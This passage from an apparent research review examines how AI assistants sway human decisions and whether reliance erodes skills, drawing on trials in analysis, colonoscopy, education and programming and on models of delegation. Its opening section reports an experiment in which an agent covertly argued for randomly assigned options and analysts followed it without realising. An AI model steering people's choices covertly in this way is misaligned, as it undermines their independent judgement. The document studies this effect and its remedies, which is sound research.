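| Farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Close the service | Extend it |

The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for the option the coin had selected. It was not to falsify data, and had to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants did not know that the agent had been assigned an option to favor, and none guessed.

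On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned towards the alternative. That difference is M in Dahl's formula if we treat the agent's lean as the act. The agent therefore had a good deal of power over the analysis on this task, although the analysts could have overruled it at any time.

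When participants had taken a side and the agent then disagreed, they switched in 60 per cent of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first on 77 per cent of the decisions. On 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### How the steps settled the conclusion

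The agent's lean towards one final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. It moved people's choices by 17 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time if the lean had no effect. The lean may also have led some people to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate, but that 23-point result is even less certain.

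The analysts may have had less control over their recommendations, the decision that mattered most, than it seemed. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. They had not planned this analysis, and the gain over guessing was only about ten people, so the result is only suggestive.

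Suppose farmers who take the advice buy more fertiliser, so their yield rises by 6 per cent per hectare but only 1 per cent per dollar. An analyst who measures yield per hectare will find that the service easily meets the board's target, while one who measures yield per dollar will find that it fails. Each then makes the recommendation that fits her result, without the agent having to say anything more about it.

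Some of these choices also involve priorities. Weighting farms by production, rather than equally, counts a large farm more than a small one. If the service mostly helps small farms, the weighting partly determines whose benefit counts. A cooperative's members might reasonably debate which weighting to use, but in the trial a coin flip usually decided it.

Nobody checking the reports for mistakes would have found these choices, and the agent probably reduced the number of mistakes in them. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The cooperative might well prefer the AI-assisted work, and could be right to, but it couldn't tell from a low error rate who had chosen the priorities.

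### What the analysts said afterwards

When participants explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but just 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

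The 15 per cent figure doesn't prove that the rest were unaware of the agent's influence. An analyst asked by a client why she measured yield per dollar might naturally answer that farmers care about costs, and see no need to add where the idea came from. But a reader of her report would still take the choice of measure as her independent judgement. Interviews are therefore a weak way to find out how much people rely on AI.

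The analysts may also have been persuaded, which is different from deferring. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which happened. Many of the analysts might pass the test of whether they would accept the same conclusion from another source, because the arguments were honest and reasonable. But the agent usually presented only one side, and most of the analysts would presumably have found the opposite argument just as convincing if the agent had been randomly assigned to make it.

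### How far the trial can be trusted

The main effect, a difference of 72 points, is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 people. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration guards against choosing an analysis to suit the results, so registering late calls for more caution about the borderline findings, but it could hardly explain the main effect.

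It is less clear whether the result would hold in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might push its preference less hard. The trial also used only one invented task, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. An agronomist who had to defend the choice of measure to members of a real cooperative would probably think harder about it.

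However, when the researchers let an agent do the analysis without assigning it a side, it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. This tendency would matter most if many analysts used the same model. The result also adds to the doubt about Anthropic's finding that people make most of the planning decisions when they use Claude Code, since some of those decisions may follow the agent's default choices.

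### People who resist advice

Older research on advice seems to point the other way. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. If people treated AI advice the same way, the AI's leanings would have much less effect.

Timing may explain part of the difference. People can move part of the way towards advice only if they already have an estimate, and in the coin-flip trial the agent usually spoke first. But timing can't explain all of it, because most of the analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Participants in the experiment on hidden aims had also rated their options beforehand. Perhaps people resist a bare number from a stranger more than they resist an argument, which AI assistants nearly always supply.

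Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less. The sample is small, but the findings are evidence against the idea that skilled people simply go along with AI.

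In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, neither experience, education nor lower trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, though fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. This is compatible with the hiring test result, because the experts who took that test were looking for invalid work. Expertise helps people see that a calculation is wrong, but gives them much less reason to question a choice that a competent colleague might have made.

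A decision aid can make skilled people perform worse, even when there is a right answer. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who examined scans with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a very small group, and the result doesn't establish how current medical AI affects skilled readers.

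The same article describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as heavily as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted that the listed price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features. The experiment didn't involve AI, so the results of the coin-flip trial may partly reflect a weakness that predates AI and that any confident adviser could exploit.

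Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. KIberblick recommends that users write down their leaning before consulting the agent. This would take very little effort, and it would have recorded what the loan officer thought before she saw the software's score. It might not have made her much harder to sway, though, since analysts in the trial who had already taken a side still usually switched when the agent disagreed.

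## Whether relying on AI wears skills down

A loan officer can protect her own judgment by writing down her view before she sees the software's score, but this won't help if years of signing recommendations have left her unable to read a set of accounts. Experiments on advice can't show whether people lose skills this way, because they usually take place in a single sitting and measure what people do while the AI is available. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and see how people manage without it.

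### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the bank's software fails for a day, and three officers each approve a loan they should have refused. One is a veteran who used to be able to spot doctored accounts but no longer can. Another joined after the software arrived and never learned how. The third could have spotted the problem, but she was busy and didn't look closely because she is used to the software catching doctored accounts. The three mistakes look the same to the bank, but only the veteran has lost a skill. The remedies also differ, since the third officer may only need to know that nothing else is checking the file.

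Each effect needs its own kind of study. To show that experts lose skills, researchers should test them without AI before they start using it and again later, and compare them with similar experts who never used it. Without that comparison, anything else that changed in the meantime could explain a decline. To show that AI stops beginners from learning, researchers can randomly assign some of them to learn with it and then test everyone without it. Reduced effort should disappear quickly once people know that no help is coming or that mistakes will have consequences, whereas a lost skill would take time to rebuild. Few studies so far can separate the three effects.

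### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

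Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. The fall matters to patients because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study was not randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and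 sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

Some of the decline could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. Most of the overall decline came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent.

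The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the patients may have changed. The data also fit an explanation suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, that the software looked helpful in those trials partly because doctors who were used to it did worse than normal when it was off.

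Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the software on other days, so they may just have stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support. Both results are signs of reduced attention, which a doctor could presumably correct much faster than a lost skill.

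### Longer studies without a decline

A Norwegian trial took the software away and went on measuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

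| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before first using it. The less experienced doctors' apparent rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

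This is the most direct evidence on recovery, but it is weaker than you might expect from the number of colonoscopies. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones had about two years of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The count also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, so the missed growths there may have been mostly small ones that the Norwegian count would have left out.

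The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade once the software is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, complicates this explanation. It covers a single Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. The analysis included 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection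 did not decline in the rooms without AI, even though the software remained in use in the others. However, doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could have masked some harm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on deskilling among clinicians and called it an early signal, which is fair. Together, the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results make only a weak case that AI has already made experienced doctors lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials, in which chance would decide whether each doctor worked first with AI or without it.

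### Students who practised with GPT-4

Researchers have much better evidence that AI can stop people from learning skills in the first place. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning, such as to give hints rather than answers. A comparison group had no AI.

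During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the comparison group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. When everyone then worked without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than the comparison group, which had practised without it. The GPT Tutor students largely avoided this harm. A change in the syllabus or the time of year can't explain the result, because the comparison group learned the same material over the same period.

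The GPT Base students are like the recruit at the bank. Describing their result as skill loss is misleading, because they had not mastered the material in the first place. They had practised less than their scores suggested, because they used GPT-4 as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch". The results for GPT Tutor also show that assisted work is a poor guide to learning. Its users scored more than twice as high as the comparison group in practice, but had no similar advantage once the AI was gone.

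Other teaching experiments have had better results. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems, some with help that ChatGPT had written in advance. Scores rose by 17 per cent for people who had ChatGPT's help, and by less than 2 per cent for people who had no help. The help consisted of worked solutions to study, and people could not hand their problems to a chatbot. Together with the results for GPT Tutor, this is evidence that some uses of AI are worse for skills than others.

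### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to them. The programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

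The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. That gap of 17 percentage points means the AI group's average was about a quarter lower, a larger difference than the 17 per cent fall among the mathematics students. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

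Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 min |
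| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 min |

People who had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it scored more than twice as high as those who simply took the code. But only 26 people in the trial used AI, so only a handful took each approach. They also chose their own approach, and more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. The overall gap between people who used AI and those who didn't is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to those two groups.

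Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. If so, some of the frustration an assistant removes is useful. A programmer might still reasonably accept learning less if she will use Trio only once. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, which may have discouraged the AI group from stopping to learn.

### Giving up sooner

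Using AI may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants worked through fraction problems, and some participants could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on getting answers right.

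In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, while those who had worked without it solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped nearly twice as many. But the comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying the chatbot's answers. The study excluded 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it.

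The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, while those who hadn't solved 77 per cent. AI users also skipped 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 7 per cent for the others, a difference that chance could explain. The harm was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. As in the programming trial, people chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference.

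People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the lower scores more likely come from missed practice on the harder problems, less willingness to struggle, or irritation at losing the chatbot. Liu and colleagues emphasise willingness, and suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Repeating the experiment with payment for correct answers would help to test this. If the gap disappeared, the people who had used AI could still do the problems but had stopped trying.

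A widely publicised study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is harder to interpret. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for a session in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. Weaker connectivity during a task is also poor evidence of lost skill. A person's brain would probably be less active in some ways while she used a calculator, but that wouldn't show that she had become worse at arithmetic.

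### How long the effects last

The strongest experiments measured only short-term effects. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the programming tasks. Their results show that a session with AI can leave people less able or less willing to do similar work immediately afterwards. Neither team tested people after a year of daily use, when small effects might have accumulated or people might have learned to use AI in ways that protect their skills.

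A few results cover longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised study by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses in performance. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. A decline over a year would be harder to explain as momentary inattention, but other changes at work could also have contributed. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines results from many studies of university students, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This doesn't support the idea that harm builds up steadily, but it doesn't rule it out.

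A drop in performance when AI is withdrawn is not enough to show deskilling, because people may just be returning to the level they started at. Shen and Tamkin describe earlier research in which consultants without technical training did better data science with AI, but kept none of the improvement when they lost it. The researchers compared AI to an "exoskeleton", a frame that makes its wearer stronger only while she has it on. To show deskilling, a study would have to compare how well people do without AI after using it with how well they would have done if they had never used it.

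Whether the damage can be undone depends on which effect caused it. Reduced effort should be the easiest to reverse, and the Norwegian results are at least consistent with a quick recovery. A veteran who is out of practice has earlier skill to build on, but the recruit would have to learn from the beginning, when she may have a full workload and no one to teach her. This makes the evidence from beginners more worrying for the long term than the evidence from doctors.

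### Judging work that one can no longer do

Losing the ability to do a task would matter less if people could still judge whether an AI had done it well. Sometimes they can. A diner can notice that the soup is too salty without knowing how to cook, and a programmer can run code to see whether it crashes. In other cases, judging takes nearly the same skill as doing the task. A doctor can dismiss a false mark on the screen by looking at it, but to notice an adenoma that the software missed, she has to find it herself.

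Research on airline pilots, from before today's AI assistants, suggests that years of supervising automation do not keep many pilots good at the mental work supervision needs. Pilots on modern airliners fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight and supervise the automation for the rest. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises work by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' hand-flying skills held up well in a simulator, but 38 to 44 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness, such as keeping track of what the aircraft was doing.

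Park and colleagues, who calibrate a mathematical model of skill loss to this and other studies, treat the failures as a loss of skills the pilots once had. That is plausible, because pilots must master these tasks in training. But without a comparison with similar pilots who used less automation, it is hard to tell how much the autopilot contributed to the failures. Pilots may have kept their hand-flying skill because they fly by hand for a few minutes on each trip, which would suggest that a little regular practice does much to preserve a skill.

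Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test the skills people need to supervise AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind Trio. It left out writing code, which Shen and Tamkin expect to matter less as AI improves. The AI group's lower score is evidence that people who let an AI do unfamiliar work may become worse at checking that work. But the quiz didn't let people run tests or ask a second AI to explain the code, as they could in a real job. It also didn't test whether they would notice an AI's lean, which even the skilled analysts in the coin-flip trial mostly followed.

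None of these experiments measured the skill of judging work separately from the skill of doing it over a long period. A bank could do this by having some officers only review the software's assessments for a year while others also assessed one file in five from scratch. It could then plant errors in a set of assessments and compare how many each group caught. If the officers who only reviewed did just as well, the bank could safely let the software write every assessment. If they did worse, it would need to keep paying officers to do some work that the software could do faster.

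## Models in which reliance and skill loss feed each other

A junior loan officer who lets software assess a third of her files gets a third less practice. If her own assessments then get worse, or improve more slowly, the software's look better by comparison, and she has a reason to hand over more files. This loop could turn a modest habit into complete reliance. Oberman's model of advice does not include this loop because it treats a person's unaided skill as fixed.

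There is little direct evidence for the whole loop, in which relying on AI erodes skill and losing skill increases reliance. According to *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Subramanya and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers twice and found that heavier users of generative AI tended to be more dependent on it, and that more dependent workers tended to report losing more skill. But the workers judged their own skill loss, and nobody tested their skills. Several groups have therefore used mathematical models to work out where the loop would lead if it exists.

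### Skill and delegation in two equations

The clearest model is by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. It follows one person who faces many similar tasks and gets feedback on the results. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that her unaided work is as good as possible. Her delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she hands to the AI, whose own skill is a. Both s and p change over time:

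change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

change in p = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) stands for learning. She learns from the tasks she does herself, and learns more when she has more room to improve. The term Dps stands for skill lost through disuse, which grows with the share she delegates and with her current skill. D is the strength of this loss relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for mathematical reasons and do not claim that people learn exactly this way.

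In the second equation, she delegates more when the expected error in her own work, (1 − s)², is larger than the expected error in the AI's, (1 − a)². If her skill is 0.4 and the AI's is 0.5, the errors are 0.36 and 0.25, so she delegates more. If she becomes better than the AI, she delegates less. The constant k determines how fast her habits change.

Suppose first that the bank fixes the share of files that go to the software, so only skill can change. Skill stops changing when learning and decay balance, which happens at:

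s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Dp)

With p = 0.3 and D = 2, this is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. An officer who starts at 0.9 declines to 0.54, and one who starts at 0.2 improves to 0.54. If the bank later cuts the share to 0.1, both will rise to about 0.82. A fixed amount of delegation causes some loss of skill, but the loss is predictable and the bank can undo it.

### Two lasting outcomes and a tipping threshold

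When people choose how much to delegate based on results, there are two lasting outcomes. Either their skill rises to 1 and they stop delegating, or their skill falls to zero and they delegate everything.

In the model, two officers with the same initial skill can end up with different levels of skill because one delegates more at first. Suppose both have a skill of 0.4 and use software with a skill of 0.5, under the paper's default settings (D = 2 and k = 3). If one officer starts by delegating 20 per cent of her files, she catches up with the software after about two units of the model's time, and from then on she has less and less reason to use it. If the other starts at 30 per cent, her skill rises to about 0.43, stalls and then falls, while she hands over more and more files.

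A tipping threshold separates the two lasting states, and a system that crosses it moves by itself towards the other state. People with less skill cross it at a lower level of delegation, which fits the evidence that AI harms beginners' learning more than experts' skills. But even a highly skilled person will cross it if she delegates enough.

For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the threshold has a simple formula:

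p = (1 − a)/(1 − (1 − D)a)

This point, with skill at a and delegation at p, is called a saddle point. A person exactly at this point stays there, but a slight push usually sends her towards one of the two lasting outcomes. The formula gives the share of delegation at which her skill would settle at exactly the AI's level. With D = 2, this share is 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.8, and 0.05 when it is 0.9. As AI improves, a person needs more skill to match it, which she can gain only by delegating very little.

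A bank could raise the threshold by making officers count the long-term value of their own skill. Huang and Vishnoi model this as a penalty on delegated work. If the software's skill is 0.8, a penalty of 0.05 makes officers treat it as 0.7, and the saddle point's delegation level rises from 0.11 to about 0.18. Overestimating the software lowers the threshold. This matters in lending because results come slowly and officers have to rely on their impression of how good the software is.

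### Why early gains can come before losses

When the officer delegates 30 per cent of her files, her average error immediately falls from 0.36 to 0.327, because the software does better on the files it handles. But an identical officer without software gets more practice, and in this example her results overtake the assisted officer's after about a quarter of a unit of time. In the long run, the assisted officer's results are only as good as the software's, while the unassisted officer's approach perfection.

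Huang and Vishnoi prove that the assisted person's advantage always ends by the time someone practising alone would have caught up with the AI. Catching up from a starting skill of 0.4 takes 0.7 units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5, and 10.9 units if it is 0.9. With a better AI, the losses can therefore take much longer to appear, and a bank that ran a short trial might see only the gains.

This result assumes that people who practise alone eventually surpass the AI. If the AI is better than anyone could become, the assisted officer still loses her skill, but her work doesn't fall behind theirs as long as the AI remains available and does what she wants. Since AI already outperforms experts at some tasks, the lost skill may matter less for everyday results than for catching the AI's rare mistakes, or for choosing a different answer from the AI's when several are defensible.

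The officers in this model also respond only to current results, but Caosun and Aral (2026) argue in *The Augmentation Trap* that even a decision-maker who fully foresees the erosion of skill may adopt AI. A bank might reasonably accept less skilled officers in ten years in return for better lending now. The officers could disagree, because they will need their skills if they want to work elsewhere.

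Huang and Vishnoi find the same pattern when they vary their assumptions, for example by giving people several skills or letting them learn from the AI's work. When people can learn from the AI, the low outcome is no longer zero. If the AI's skill is 0.8, decay has a strength of 2 and learning from the AI has a strength of 1, skill settles at about 0.27.

The model has not been fitted to data from real people, though the paper uses invented data to show how this could be done. According to the paper, evidence against the model would include finding that early reliance has no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled. The prediction that people end up delegating everything or nothing already seems too extreme, since many people go on using AI for part of their work. But the model covers one kind of task at a time, so partial use could still fit it if, for example, someone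 delegates all her routine emails and none of her difficult conversations.

### A claimed threshold for AI capability

Park and colleagues go further and estimate how capable AI can become before human skill collapses. Written with the same letters, their equations are:

change in s = r(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − p) − fsp

change in p = p(1 − p) × [g(a − s) + cP]

Here r is the rate of learning and f the rate of forgetting. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and g measures how strongly they respond to that gap. The term cP represents social pressure, where P is the average level of delegation in the population and c is the strength of the pressure.

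Social pressure can make people delegate even when their own work is better than the software's. In the paper's standard settings, g and c are both 0.5. If an officer's skill exceeds the software's by 0.1 but her colleagues delegate 20 per cent of their files, the term in brackets is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, so she delegates more. In the model, colleagues who use AI make others more likely to use it, but nobody follows the example of a colleague who refuses.

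Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's capability was below 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 for a capability of 0.85, 0.16 for 0.90 and 0.05 for 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85, where skill fell most steeply.

But this number depends heavily on the simulated people's initial skill and reliance on AI. They began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10 per cent of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 was slightly better than they were. When Park and colleagues solved the equations for people who started with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent, skill stayed near 1 at every level of AI capability below 1. They attribute the lower threshold in the simulations to random fluctuations that push some people past the tipping point. Even so, a more skilled population would presumably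 pass that point only with a more capable AI, so 0.85 is not a general limit for society.

The simulations also tested a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. With the AI's capability at 0.9, the results were:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that a 20 per cent rule, or one day a week without AI, leaves people with 92 per cent more skill than no rule. That is correct, but people with no rule lose most of their skill. Under the rule, skill still falls from about 0.8 to 0.31, well below the 0.5 that they treat as resilient. They say in the introduction that this policy preserves the majority of human capability, but people keep less than half of the skill they started with. If the model were right, one day a week without AI would be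 far too little.

### Fitting the model to evidence

Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to studies of four groups: mathematics students who used GPT-4, doctors who used colonoscopy software, people who used satellite navigation and airline pilots. They calculated each group's rate from a single measured decline. The students' scores were 17 per cent lower after four sessions, which gives a rate of 0.047 per session. If the scores had been 50 per cent lower, a rate of 0.173 would have fitted just as well. Because some rate would fit any decline, these fits do not test the model, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that no data are left over to test it with.

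Some of the declines are also doubtful. The students scored lower because they had learned less, rather than because they had forgotten what they knew. Park and colleagues treat a 38 per cent failure rate on a test of pilots as a 38 per cent loss of skill in the average pilot.

Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of school students, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But it measures delegation by the share of people with internet access, which is a very poor measure of how much mathematics students hand over to machines. The scores also end in 2022, before students had made much use of generative AI.

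The test also leaves out the feedback loop, because Park and colleagues put the figures for internet access into the skill equation but did not test the equation in which falling skill leads to more delegation. Without that equation, the model no longer has two lasting outcomes or a tipping threshold. Even a perfect fit would show only that scores fell more where internet use grew more, which could have many other causes. Park and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish causation, and describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

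### What should already be visible

Park and colleagues compared real AI systems with the threshold by dividing the systems' scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. On the medical test, GPT-4 already scored the maximum of 1.00. In the model, once capability reaches 1, people can't keep their skill in the long run.

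The faster a skill fades, the sooner a collapse should appear. In the simulations, people forget at a rate of 0.03 per step. The rate fitted to the colonoscopy study is 0.02 per week, so one step corresponds to about a week and a half, and the whole simulation to a little under six years. Nearly two-thirds of that time would have passed between March 2023 and December 2026, so if their skills fade at this rate, doctors, lawyers and programmers who were free to delegate should by now be much worse at working alone.

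The colonoscopy studies found nothing close to this among experienced doctors. That is evidence against a rapid, general collapse, but it is weak because the studies concerned specialised software, and few researchers have tested professionals who use general-purpose assistants.

The model could still be right despite this test in two ways, but both make it less useful. First, at the rate fitted to pilots, the same 200 steps would take about 250 years, so a lack of visible decline would not show whether the model is right or wrong. Second, AI systems may be much less capable in real work than in exams, and Park and colleagues do treat their figures as upper limits. In that case, nobody can tell from the exam scores whether AI has passed the threshold.

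### Whether lost skill can come back

Park and colleagues describe the loss of skill as nearly irreversible. The main reason is that they assume, in their first equation, that learning is proportional to s + 0.01, where s is skill. Someone with no skill therefore learns very slowly however hard she practises, and without the added 0.01 she would not learn at all.

They justify this assumption by saying that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. That example shows that learning one skill can require another, not that learning a skill requires already having some of it. Every child starts algebra knowing none and learns it from teachers and books. The assumption is more plausible for a whole society that has also lost its teachers, and the authors recommend protecting training programmes and apprenticeships for this reason.

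Even with this assumption, relearning is much faster than the paper suggests. One passage estimates that people would need about 2,000 steps without AI to go from no skill to 0.5, and another that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But solving the equation with the paper's standard settings gives about 92 steps from no skill to 0.5. The 2,000-step estimate seems to ignore that learning speeds up as skill returns. Another passage gives a much closer recovery time of 78 steps. Someone who delegated everything would also take about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so in this model people can regain a skill about as fast as they lose it.

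People in the model stay trapped at low skill because they keep delegating. As long as the AI is available and does better than they do, they have no reason to practise. Continued delegation is also the trap in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where anyone with even a little skill recovers fully if the AI is taken away. The low-skill outcome is less frightening in one respect, because a society that decided to rebuild a skill could do so. But it would have to accept worse results while people relearned, and competition might make those results very damaging.

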